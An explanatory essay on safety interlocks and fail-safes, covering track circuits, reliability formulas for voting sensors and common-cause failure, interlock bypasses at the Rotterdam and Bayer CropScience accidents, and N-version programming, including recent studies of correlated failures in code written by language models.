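# Bypassing Safety Interlocks, and the Case for Simple Fail-Safes Around Learned Controllers

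## What interlocks and fail-safes do, and why people disable them

A safety interlock is a device that prevents or stops an action unless a stated safety condition holds. A microwave oven has one in its door that cuts the power when the door opens. Factories fit them to machine guards, railways to signals, and refineries to furnaces and pressure vessels. *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), which Boeing prepared for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), adds that an interlock works "without operator intervention", whereas an alarm is useless until somebody notices it.

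In a refinery furnace, liquid flows through metal tubes while gas burners heat them from outside, and the moving liquid carries the heat away. If the flow stops and the burners keep firing, the tubes overheat and split, and the liquid pours into the flames. A low-flow interlock is designed to prevent this. A sensor measures the flow, a relay or small computer compares the reading with a fixed minimum, and a valve cuts off the burner gas if the reading is too low. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. Lundteigen and Rausand (2018), in *Chapter 1. Introduction*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call the three parts the sensor, the logic solver and the final element. In other interlocks, the final element might be a brake or a switch that cuts the power to a saw.

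The wiring between the parts also needs to make a break detectable. In one of their examples, a pressure sensor sends a current of 4 milliamps at the bottom of its range and 20 at the top. A cut cable carries no current, which is outside the signal range, so the logic solver registers a fault rather than low pressure.

### Two ways to fail

A dangerous failure is a fault that leaves an interlock unable to act when the hazard comes, so the furnace interlock would do nothing when the flow stops. The interlock might also cut the gas when the flow is fine, which is called a spurious trip or nuisance trip. Broken parts cause some spurious trips, but a healthy sensor can cause them too. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a fire detector that responds to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame.

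A safety system can fail to trip when it should or trip when it shouldn't, and making one failure rarer tends to make the other more common. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, shows why with two shutdown valves in a row on one pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow, so an emergency shutdown fails only if both stick open. But either valve can also close when nothing is wrong, and with two valves that happens about twice as often as with one. Lundteigen and Rausand put it as "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations". If two sensors must instead agree before the plant trips, a single false reading can't cause a trip, but a single dead sensor can block one. Voting among three or more sensors reduces this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

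Engineers measure dangerous failures by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function does not work when needed. Lundteigen and Rausand multiply this probability by how often the hazard arises to get the frequency of hazardous events. Suppose a furnace loses its flow once every five years, and the interlock misses one such event in a hundred. The tubes then overheat about once every 500 years. If someone switches the interlock off, the probability of failure becomes 1, and the tubes overheat once every five years.

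Spurious trips get less attention than dangerous failures, partly because of a name. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, calls a fault that causes a spurious trip a "safe failure". The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* objects that there is nothing safe about it, and the objection seems right. A trip interrupts production and strains equipment, and the restart afterwards is risky. Spurious trips also erode trust, and Ye warns that operators who stop trusting an interlock may bypass it, temporarily or for good. A bypassed interlock will not act when it is needed, just as if it had failed dangerously.

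### Fail-safe design: the railway track circuit

In a fail-safe design, the likely faults, such as lost power or a broken wire, put the system in a safe state, which it can enter and stay in without harm. NIOSH set a stricter test, which requires the system to stay safe after any single failure in the interlock, whenever it happens.

The railway track circuit is the classic fail-safe. William Robinson invented it, and a railway first used it in 1872. *Automatic Train Control Technology* describes the simplest form. Insulated joints divide the track into electrically separate blocks. A battery at one end of a block sends current along one rail, through a relay (an electromagnetic switch) at the far end, and back along the other rail. This current holds the relay up, which keeps the signal green. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and most of the current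 flows through them instead of the relay, so the relay drops and the signal turns red.

A snapped wire, a dead battery or a burnt-out relay coil also stops current flowing through the relay, so the relay drops and the block shows as occupied. If the green lamp itself fails, drivers must treat the dark signal as an order to stop. The relay uses gravity to pull its contacts down because a spring might break. At least one contact in each pair contains carbon, so the two cannot weld together in the green position.

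Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019) describes the circuit as one that detects the *absence* of a train. This is a clever design because a signal can turn green only with positive evidence that the track is clear. The drawback is that a blown fuse or a stolen cable stops trains that were in no danger, and until technicians find the fault, the company has to signal trains by hand and run them slowly.

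A rival design shows the benefit of the delay. In a "check-in/check-out" system, equipment records a train when it enters a block and clears the record when the train enters the next one. If the power fails, the record may be lost, and staff then have to find every train before service can safely resume. An ordinary track circuit needs no memory, so it shows the true position again as soon as the current returns.

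### When stopping is not safe

All of this relies on stopping being safe. A stopped train is usually safe, and so is a cold furnace. Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students whether it is always safe to stop a train, to stop a lift between two floors, or to turn off an aircraft's engine. Turning off the engine is plainly unsafe, at least when the aircraft has only one and no runway is within gliding distance.

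A rocket is a clearer example because its safe state disappears within seconds. While clamps still hold it to the pad, shutting down the engines ends the launch attempt. Shortly after lift-off, the same command drops a vehicle full of propellant back towards the ground. A spurious trip that would have been an expensive nuisance on the pad now causes an accident, even though the sensor and logic are unchanged.

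The designer of an interlock for a vehicle in flight cannot let every fault lead to a stop. One alternative is an energise-to-trip interlock, which needs power to trip and so does nothing when it loses power, the reverse of the track circuit. Another is fail-operational design, in which the system keeps working normally despite a fault. That usually takes spare channels and some way of deciding which one to trust when they disagree. Safety actions triggered by mistake can be dangerous on the ground too. A spurious airbag deployment at speed can cause a crash, and a valve that closes by mistake on the outlet of a pressurised separator can create the hazard the safety system is meant to prevent.

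### Why people bypass interlocks

A bypass is any deliberate disabling of an interlock, authorised or not. On 21 August 2017, a bypass at the Esso refinery in Rotterdam led to a fire that destroyed a furnace. An electrical fault had set off a chain of trips that shut down six furnaces, and the crew decided to restart them at once. According to *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics?* (Human Factors Engineering, 2019), a Dutch consultancy's reading of the public reports, the pump feeding one furnace overheated and stopped at 20:25, and the low-flow interlock correctly cut the burners. The operator at the control panel did not know that the spare pump was out for maintenance, and about 250 alarms were arriving every ten minutes. The crew assumed that the flow meters were faulty. At 20:29 they bypassed the interlock at a local panel and relit the furnace with nothing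 flowing through it. Fifty minutes later a fire broke out. (*Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022) puts the pump failure at 20:05, but 20:25 fits better because the furnace was first restarted at 20:09.) Nobody was hurt, and the unit was out of service for about a year.

False alarms may have taught the crew to distrust the meters. Human Factors Engineering asked whether the same alarm had been wrong in the preceding weeks, and complained that the public investigations had left out such human factors.

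People bypass interlocks in several different situations, and the Rotterdam case sits awkwardly between two of them.

The least controversial reason to disable an interlock is maintenance. A technician cannot test or replace a sensor without taking it out of service, so someone should do its job in the meantime. Under eCFR's *§ 250.869 General platform operations*, the US federal rule for offshore oil and gas platforms, operators may take only the minimum number of safety devices out of service. They must flag each one and have people monitor the bypassed function, ready to shut the process in.

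Operators bypass some interlocks at start-up for a different reason, which is that the safety condition cannot hold until the process is running. A low-flow interlock, for example, would block start-up because nothing is flowing yet. Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?* describes plants that routinely bypass safety functions during start-ups, shutdowns and transitions, in effect relying on a team of operators and managers instead. This is worrying because many things go wrong in those periods. Some interlocks exist only for start-up, such as the timer that makes an operator wait to light a gas burner while air clears any leftover gas from the firebox. CCPS's *A safety device can't protect you if it is bypassed!* (2025), a bulletin from the American chemical engineers' process safety centre, attributes many explosions and deaths to bypasses of that timer.

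In an emergency override, somebody judges that obeying the interlock would do more harm than ignoring it. That can be true for a vehicle in flight. In a plant, the harm from obeying is often financial. A SAPIA account of a refinery deflagration in South Africa includes a request to force the state of the emergency shutdown system. The control systems analyst asked for the override form, then made the change without it "to save the plant", on a promise that the paperwork would follow.

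The last of these is the defeat, an unauthorised bypass. NIOSH describes a woman who injured her hand in a machine that trimmed plastic bottles. The machine had clear safety doors that shut it off when opened, but a manager had had them removed so that operators could reach jammed bottles more easily. Eight bolts and a rod had held the doors on, so the removal was deliberate. The fact that a manager made the decision suggests that "unauthorised" should mean "without the safety review", not merely "without permission".

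By that test Rotterdam was a defeat, though it looked like a start-up bypass to the people doing it. CCPS reports that the company had recognised the danger years earlier and programmed timers to end any low-flow bypass after five minutes, but had left the old manual switches in place. Operators thought five minutes was too short and kept using the switches without following the required procedure. After the fire, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes had been enough.

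Marsh and CCPS draw different lessons from the fire. Marsh would allow the removal of a safety-critical trip only for maintenance or testing, "regardless of inconvenience". CCPS accepts that start-up sometimes needs a bypass, but wants each bypass to have a timer, a permit and a hazard review. The CCPS rule is more workable, if only because operators who can never start their plant will soon find their own way round the interlock.

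### How an interlock becomes a legacy interlock

The Rotterdam operators believed, in effect, that their timer did not fit the way they actually started the furnace. They were wrong, but such complaints are sometimes justified. A legacy interlock is kept from an earlier design or way of operating, and its sensor or limit may no longer fit current use.

The sensor may have aged. The practices that HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, looks for include inspection for deterioration and "unexpected modifications", as well as regular tests to reveal hidden dangerous faults. Geus and Kieskamp (2017), in *De invloed van veroudering van installaties ('ageing') op de oorzaak van ongevallen*, found that ageing caused or helped to cause about 30% of accidents at Dutch sites holding large amounts of hazardous substances. That figure covers installations in general, so it is not a failure rate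 for sensors.

An interlock can also fail when its sensor still works but the thing it senses has changed. A track circuit depends on wheels making good electrical contact with the rails. When they don't, the circuit misses the train, a dangerous failure that railways call loss of shunt. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Bulletin 2025-05* (2025) describes a fatal collision in which a locomotive running without cars struck a truck at a crossing whose gates and lights had not activated. Preliminary information indicated that the crew had not followed the special rules for equipment with too few axles to trigger the warnings reliably.

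Those rules compensate for a sensor that no longer works for every train. *Seeking answers on 'loss of shunt'*, in Trains magazine, reports that Union Pacific makes any train with fewer than 30 axles slow down for certain crossings on one stretch of the California coast, where people suspect that salt air and light traffic cause the problem. Canadian National instead blames trains with light equipment, few axles and freshly trued wheels. *FRA*, Johnston's news report on a possible remedy, says that years of investigation have not quantified the causes. The Federal Railroad Administration has proposed adding a yes-or-no box for loss of shunt to the form railroads use to report crossing failures.

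A limit can also go out of date even when all the hardware works. If engineers change a furnace's burners or feed, the minimum flow from the original design may now be too high, and the furnace will trip unnecessarily. It may just as easily be too low, so that the furnace keeps running when it should trip. Operators see every unnecessary trip, but a dangerous fault stays hidden until a test or an accident exposes it. An old interlock can therefore seem overcautious to the people who work with it and still fail to trip when it should.

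### Learned controllers

Interlocks have traditionally guarded against errors by human operators and by controllers whose rules an engineer wrote. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. It may fly a drone or steer a car very well, but nobody can check its rules line by line, and good test results do not guarantee good behaviour in a situation unlike anything in its training. An old remedy is to add a safety layer, a separate mechanism that can block, change or replace the controller's commands, with a runtime monitor that determines when a simpler backup controller should take over. This layer is itself an interlock and has the same problems. It can miss a hazard or intervene when there is none, and in flight it may have no safe state to fall back on.

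Three questions remain. When is bypassing an interlock justified, given that the person who wants to do it may be wrong about the sensor? How much do extra sensors help, and how many spurious trips and how much complexity do they add? Does a learned controller need a simple, non-learned safety layer that it cannot override?

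## Reliability calculations: what extra sensors gain and cost

Whether a second sensor makes a furnace safer or just shuts it down more often depends on the voting rule, which sets how many sensors must report danger before the gas valve closes. The rule is usually written as M out of N. In a 1-out-of-2 pair either sensor can shut down the furnace, while in a 2-out-of-2 pair both must agree.

All the calculations in this section use the same hypothetical but plausible low-flow sensor. On average, it has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, meaning a failure that stays hidden until a test or a real emergency. Technicians test the sensor once a year (every 8,760 hours) and fix any faults they find. It also raises an average of five false alarms per million hours, and each takes 24 hours to repair.

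### Voting formulas

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the standard approximations for the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. Right after a test, the sensor works. The chance that it has silently failed then rises in almost a straight line, and by the end of the year it reaches $\lambda\tau$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and $\tau$ is the time between tests. The average over the year is half of that:

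$$\text{PFD}_{\text{single}} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 8760}{2} \approx 0.0044$$

So the sensor would miss about one emergency in 230.

A 1-out-of-2 pair misses an emergency only if both sensors are dead. The probability of this at time $t$ after the test is $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, or 0.000026. That is one emergency in 39,000. Squaring the single sensor's average gives one in 52,000, which is too optimistic because both sensors are least reliable at the same time of year, just before the test.

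In a 2-out-of-2 pair, one dead sensor blocks a trip, so the PFD doubles to $\lambda\tau$, or 0.0088. A 2-out-of-3 group fails when any two of its sensors are dead. Each of the three possible pairs contributes $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, so the total PFD is $(\lambda\tau)^2$, or 0.000077.

Spurious trips go the other way. The single sensor causes 0.044 a year, or one every 23 years, and a 1-out-of-2 pair causes twice as many. To trip a 2-out-of-2 pair by mistake, one sensor must raise a false alarm and the other must do the same before technicians have repaired the first. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give a general formula for this. With $\lambda_S$ for the rate of false alarms and $R$ for the repair time, it comes to

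$$2\lambda_S^2 R \ \text{ for 2-out-of-2,} \qquad 6\lambda_S^2 R \ \text{ for 2-out-of-3}$$

which here means one spurious trip in about 95,000 years and one in about 32,000 years.

Those two numbers are not credible, partly because they assume that somebody notices the first false alarm even though it doesn't trip anything. *Safety Instrumented Systems* states this assumption and suggests a discrepancy alarm, which sounds when the sensors disagree. The formulas in PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, in effect assume that the false reading persists until the next annual test. On the same inputs, they give one spurious trip in about 560 years for the 2-out-of-2 pair and one in about 190 years for the 2-out-of-3 group. (PTQ also warns against using its simple PFD formulas for real designs.) A discrepancy alarm is cheap and provides most of the theoretical reduction in spurious trips from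 voting.

The simple PFD formulas assume that the annual test finds every fault. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) adds a term for "residual" failures, which an incomplete test misses. If the test misses one kind of fault that makes up a tenth of the total, and the sensor stays in service for ten years, its average PFD almost doubles, from 0.0044 to 0.0083. The Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out the international standard's full formulas, which also include repair times and the faults that a sensor's own diagnostics catch. These reduce to the simple versions when all the dangerous faults are hidden and repairs are quick.

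Extra sensors also have a limited benefit because sensors are only one part of an interlock. Lundteigen and Rausand add up the PFDs of the sensors, the logic solver and the final element. If the gas valve sticks once in every 200 emergencies, replacing one sensor with a pair reduces the whole interlock's misses only from about one in 110 emergencies to one in 190 at best, and any large improvement beyond that has to come from the valve.

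### Shared causes and the beta factor

The figures above for two or three sensors assume that the sensors fail independently. But two identical sensors on the same pipe may have a common-cause failure, such as when both clog with the same dirt or a technician miscalibrates both. A real example involved the Space Shuttle's hydrogen fuel sensors, whose signals all passed through one connector.

The simplest way to allow for this is the beta factor, $\beta$, the share of a sensor's failures that strike all the sensors at once. Lundteigen and Rausand treat the shared causes as one extra imaginary component, which can defeat the whole group by itself. For a 1-out-of-2 pair with $\beta$ = 5%:

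$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2} \approx 0.000023 + 0.000219 \approx 0.00024$$

A small shared fraction raises the pair's miss rate to about one emergency in 4,100, more than nine times the rate the independent formula gives. That is still 18 times lower than a single sensor's rate, but shared causes account for 90% of the remaining misses.

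| Arrangement | PFD if independent | PFD with 5% shared | Spurious trips a year if independent | Spurious trips a year with 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0.0088 | 0.0085 | 0.00001 | 0.0022 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | 0.00003 | 0.0022 |

When the calculation includes failures with shared causes, the 2-out-of-3 group looks like the best compromise. It is nearly as safe as the 1-out-of-2 pair, but it trips spuriously about once every 450 years instead of once every 12 years. This is why the arrangement is so common where a shutdown is expensive.

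By this formula, adding identical sensors can reduce the PFD of a single sensor by a factor of at most $1/\beta$, or 20 here. A third sensor, with any one of the three able to trip the furnace, would lower the PFD only from 0.00024 to 0.00022 and would add another source of false alarms. Lowering $\beta$ would help far more, for instance by using a second sensor that works on a different principle and has its own wiring. The pair's PFD is 0.00007 at $\beta$ = 1% and 0.00046 at $\beta$ = 10%.

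Another cheap improvement is to test the two sensors six months apart. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend staggering the tests because testing both sensors together makes them more dependent. In this example, staggering would roughly halve the pair's PFD, provided that a technician who finds a common-cause fault in one sensor immediately checks the other.

Hardly anyone knows $\beta$. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, which collects reported failures from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, notes that few people outside the nuclear industry have studied the field data systematically. The 5% here is an assumption, and the pair's PFD is about as uncertain. A single value of $\beta$ also doesn't cover both dangerous and spurious failures. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the two may have quite different shared causes, since a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing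 but can't make it close by mistake.

### What bypass time costs

Bypassing the whole function raises the PFD by roughly the fraction of the year it is bypassed. A one-week bypass adds 168/8,760, or 0.019, which is about 80 times the pair's PFD of 0.00024 without a bypass. Over the year, the function would fail in about one emergency in 50. A single sensor that was never bypassed would miss less than a quarter as many.

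Very little bypass time is enough to undo the benefit of a second sensor. Just over two hours a year doubles the pair's PFD. The annual test alone can do this if technicians isolate the whole function during it.

All this assumes that emergencies are spread evenly over the year, which is optimistic. If the interlock is bypassed during a start-up week, and a loss of flow is ten times as likely in that week as in any other, about one emergency in six will occur with the interlock off.

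The way out is to bypass one sensor and leave the other working. During that week the furnace has single-sensor protection, and the extra PFD is only about 0.00008 instead of 0.019. Lundteigen and Rausand make the same comparison for a pair whose repairs take a month. Isolating both sensors during each repair adds 0.00146 to the PFD, while isolating only the broken one adds 0.000037. (Their second figure omits a factor that appears in their own derivation. With the factor included, the addition is about 0.000007, so the case for isolating only one is even stronger.)

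Extra sensors also mean more repairs. A single sensor develops a fault of either kind about every 19 years, so a group of three needs a repair about every 6 years. If technicians isolated all three sensors for 24 hours at each repair, the function would be off for an additional 0.00043 of the time, which is more than the group's PFD of 0.00029. A plant that habitually bypasses the whole function for repairs may therefore get less protection from the extra sensors than it expects.

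### When to override an alarm

Suppose a furnace really loses its flow only once a century. The single sensor catches nearly all of these events, so it causes about 0.01 true trips a year and 0.044 spurious ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, then says how likely a particular trip is to be real. With $d$ for the yearly rate of real emergencies and $s$ for the yearly rate of spurious trips:

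$$p = \frac{d(1-\text{PFD})}{d(1-\text{PFD}) + s} = \frac{0.00996}{0.00996 + 0.0438} \approx 0.19$$

About 81% of the single sensor's trips are false. An operator who blames the sensor for every trip would be right four times out of five, even though the sensor is decent. About 90% of trips would be false with a 1-out-of-2 pair, and about 18% with a 2-out-of-3 group (allowing for the 5% of failures that share a cause). The share of false trips depends as much on how often emergencies happen as on the equipment. If the furnace lost its flow once every five years, only 18% of the single sensor's trips would be false.

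But it doesn't follow that the operator should ignore the alarm. Let $H_{\text{ignore}}$ be the extra harm from carrying on when the alarm is true, and $H_{\text{trip}}$ the harm of tripping when it is false, including the risks of the restart. Overriding makes sense only if

$$p \times H_{\text{ignore}} < (1-p) \times H_{\text{trip}}$$

If a burnt-out furnace is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, obeying the alarm does as much harm on average as 0.81 unnecessary shutdowns, and ignoring it does as much as about 19. The operator should therefore obey the alarm even though it is probably false. An override would be justified only if an unnecessary shutdown did at least 23% as much harm as a real loss of flow with the burners still on. That is hard to imagine for a furnace but easy to imagine for a rocket just after lift-off.

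The same inequality applies to bypassing an interlock temporarily. The plant avoids needless trips in proportion to $s$ and faces emergencies without the interlock in proportion to $d$. Both also grow in proportion to the length of the bypass, so the length cancels out of the inequality.

A 1-out-of-2 pair misses fewer emergencies than a single sensor but nearly doubles the spurious trips. With one real emergency a century, the pair does less total harm only if a missed emergency is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a spurious trip. With one every five years, that threshold falls to about 50 times. A 2-out-of-3 group has both fewer missed emergencies and fewer spurious trips than a single sensor, but it needs more hardware and maintenance.

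The rule is easy to misuse. The most dangerous mistake is to use the ordinary value of $p$ on an abnormal day. On the night of the Rotterdam fire, a pump had just stopped, so a loss of flow was far more likely than usual. Whatever the long-run record of false alarms, it was little help in judging that alarm.

An operator can also look for further evidence. The starting odds that the trip is real are about 0.23 to 1. Suppose a separate flow meter reads normal, as it would in 99% of false alarms but only 5% of real ones. That reading multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.99, reducing them to about 0.01 to 1. Overriding would now make sense if a needless trip did more than about 1% of the harm of ignoring a real alarm. This calculation assumes that the meter is independent of the sensor. If they share a pipe connection, the meter's reading is much weaker evidence, whether or not it agrees with the sensor.

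Aviation experts once assumed that $p$ was close to zero. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, recounts that in 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after descending out of the ash. Seven years later, a British Midland 737 crashed at Kegworth in England after its pilots shut down the wrong engine. Downer notes that the pilot disregarded vibration gauges that would have revealed the mistake, because such gauges had a reputation for unreliability.

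### The organisational critique of redundancy

Downer, who studies the regulation of technology, thinks the 747 shows a general problem with how engineers use redundancy. Regulators ask for safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Nobody can test that directly, because a billion hours is over 100,000 years. So engineers test each component for as long as they can and multiply the probabilities of failure. If one component fails with probability 0.0001, two such components both fail with probability 0.00000001, but only if their failures are independent.

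He gives several examples of dependence that the calculations missed. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 blew apart, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. The industry had considered losing all three practically impossible. A spare can also fail while idle. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because a backup part seldom moved and could stay broken for a long time without anybody knowing. In the voting formulas, this is a dangerous undetected failure in a part that isn't tested often enough.

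The sociologist Charles Perrow had objected more broadly in 1984 that redundancy adds parts, which interact in ways nobody foresaw. Downer reports Perrow's view that the Space Shuttle's many backups made it unpredictable even to its designers. Backups also need something to manage them, such as the voter that compares three sensors. A backup voter would need another voter to choose between the two, and so on without end. According to a 1993 report to the Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Downer, such mechanisms "just have to work correctly". In the furnace example, a voter that failed once in every 2,000 emergencies would contribute more to the PFD than the three sensors.

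The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the objection to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He argued that more guards could make a site less secure in three ways. An added component can introduce a common-mode error, a fault that disables everything at once. Guards might also pay less attention because others are on duty, which Sagan called social shirking, and managers might take bigger risks because they feel well protected, which he called overcompensation. Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, reprints a passage on common-mode errors, which points out that components designed to be independent are not necessarily independent in practice.

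The people who maintain redundant sensors might shirk. A technician who knows that one good sensor remains may leave the other broken until the next shutdown, and until then the 1-out-of-2 pair works as a single sensor. Operators might also overcompensate. The second sensor made the furnace interlock 18 times less likely to miss an emergency. If operators responded by running so close to the minimum flow that the furnace lost its flow 18 times as often, the interlock would miss as many emergencies as before, and there would be more true trips.

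Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. This is weak evidence that people really behave like this, because the simulation was built on Sagan's own hypotheses. It can show that the effects are possible, but not how large they are at a real site.

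Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, partly agrees with Sagan. He adds further ways in which a larger force might backfire, such as by weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team, and cites interviews with guards as some evidence that the effects he describes had occurred at American plants after 2001. But he insists that these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still help substantially. Sagan conceded this. Other researchers are more positive about redundancy. Downer mentions Rochlin and colleagues, who in 1987 identified it as a key strategy of organisations with very good safety records and criticised managers who wanted to cut it for efficiency.

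Bunn seems right, at least about sensors. The critics make a strong case against the very small numbers from the independent formula, but as Downer says, most of them do not object to redundancy itself. Even with shared causes at 5%, the second sensor was a large improvement. A change in how people use the equipment could reverse this conclusion, and neither the formulas nor the simulation can predict that.

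### Independently written programs

Adding sensors protects against parts that wear out or break. It protects much less against mistakes in the software that reads them, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. On its first flight in 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 had two guidance computers running the same software. Both shut down when a number was too large for the program to handle, and the rocket broke up.

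The proposed remedy was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. It relies on different people making different mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by NASA, points out that although hardware parts that wear out can fail at separate times, there is no similar reason to expect design mistakes to be independent.

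Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities separately write a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

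Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

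About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, a program can measure the angle they form, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. Every shared fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

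Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA and his former students, objected that the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had used casual methods, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also found no sign that the main UCLA study had tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The NASA-led group, using 20 programs and a more disciplined method, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

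One objection was that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty programs agree on the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed. This is true of a system that must keep working, but an interlock with a safe state can stop when the programs disagree, so the objection has more force for an interlock than for software in general. The original paper describes Swedish railway software in which two programs controlled the signals. The signals turned red if the results differed, so it was not dangerous for the programs to fail differently on the same input.

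The experimenters rejected the conclusion, sometimes drawn from their results, that N-version programming is useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs voting, an improvement of about 18 times. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been nearly 500 times. As with the sensors at a beta factor of 5%, redundancy was worth having but helped far less than multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest. A program simple enough to have no design faults would avoid this problem, and that possibility is one theoretical reason for keeping a safety layer simple.

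AI coding systems have made extra versions easy to produce, so researchers have returned to the question. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to coding agents based on 23 language models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the model or the language often made no difference, because many versions contained the same geometrical error. They computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

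Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. That may be slightly overstated, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. A good part of the benefit therefore came from outvoting one bad version, which better testing might have caught. When a group of three failed, it failed on about 416 inputs on average, nearly always because at least two of its members had made the same mistake.

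Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar results on a wider range of tasks. They tested programs written by twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Models' mistakes also overlap outside programming. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so an engineer who counts suppliers will overestimate how many independent channels a system has.

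## Accident investigations: interlocks that were disabled or removed

In a reliability calculation, a bypass is a fraction of the year in which the interlock does nothing. Accident investigators can also ask who disabled the interlock, what they were trying to do, and whether it would have prevented the accident. It probably would have in the chemical plants described here, but most of the protections disabled at Chernobyl turned out to make no difference to the accident.

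### Bypasses that had become routine

Operators at the Rotterdam refinery found the five-minute bypass timer a nuisance. AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), the magazine version of the CCPS bulletin on the fire, says that they routinely avoided it by using the old field switches, which had no time limit. Based on the times in Marsh, a five-minute bypass would have expired at about 20:34, some 48 minutes before the fire. The tubes might still have failed, but they would have had far less time to overheat.

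Dutch prosecutors concluded that Esso's main error came before the bypass. Their statement of facts, *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2023), says that Esso should have fixed the cause of the pump failure, then checked and started the pump, and only then relit the furnace. About 109 tonnes of liquid escaped, mostly toluene and xylenes. The refinery's environmental permit required staff to follow the company's own procedures, so skipping a step also broke the law. The Dutch Safety Board focused on the design instead, and Human Factors Engineering quotes its general conclusion that the installation "was not inherently safe".

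Both criticisms are fair, but the design criticism is more useful for preventing another fire, because operators had got used to working around the procedures. After the fire, the refinery added a supervisor's key requirement to every untimed bypass switch, which it could have done when it installed the timers.

On 28 August 2008, workers were restarting a pesticide unit at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia. One of its vessels, a 4,500-gallon tank called the residue treater, broke down waste that contained methomyl, a highly reactive chemical. Workers had to put solvent in the tank first, because concentrated methomyl can react too fast to stop. An interlock was meant to keep them from adding methomyl when they shouldn't, but it had been bypassed, and managers knew about it.

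The start-up was long, and several pieces of equipment were giving trouble. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, said the operators forgot the solvent (quoted in ISHN, a safety trade magazine). They had also bypassed the interlock, as in earlier runs. The tank overheated and exploded. The Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) says the explosion killed two workers and injured eight. Claims Journal (2011) compares the blast to 17 sticks of dynamite and reports damage seven miles away.

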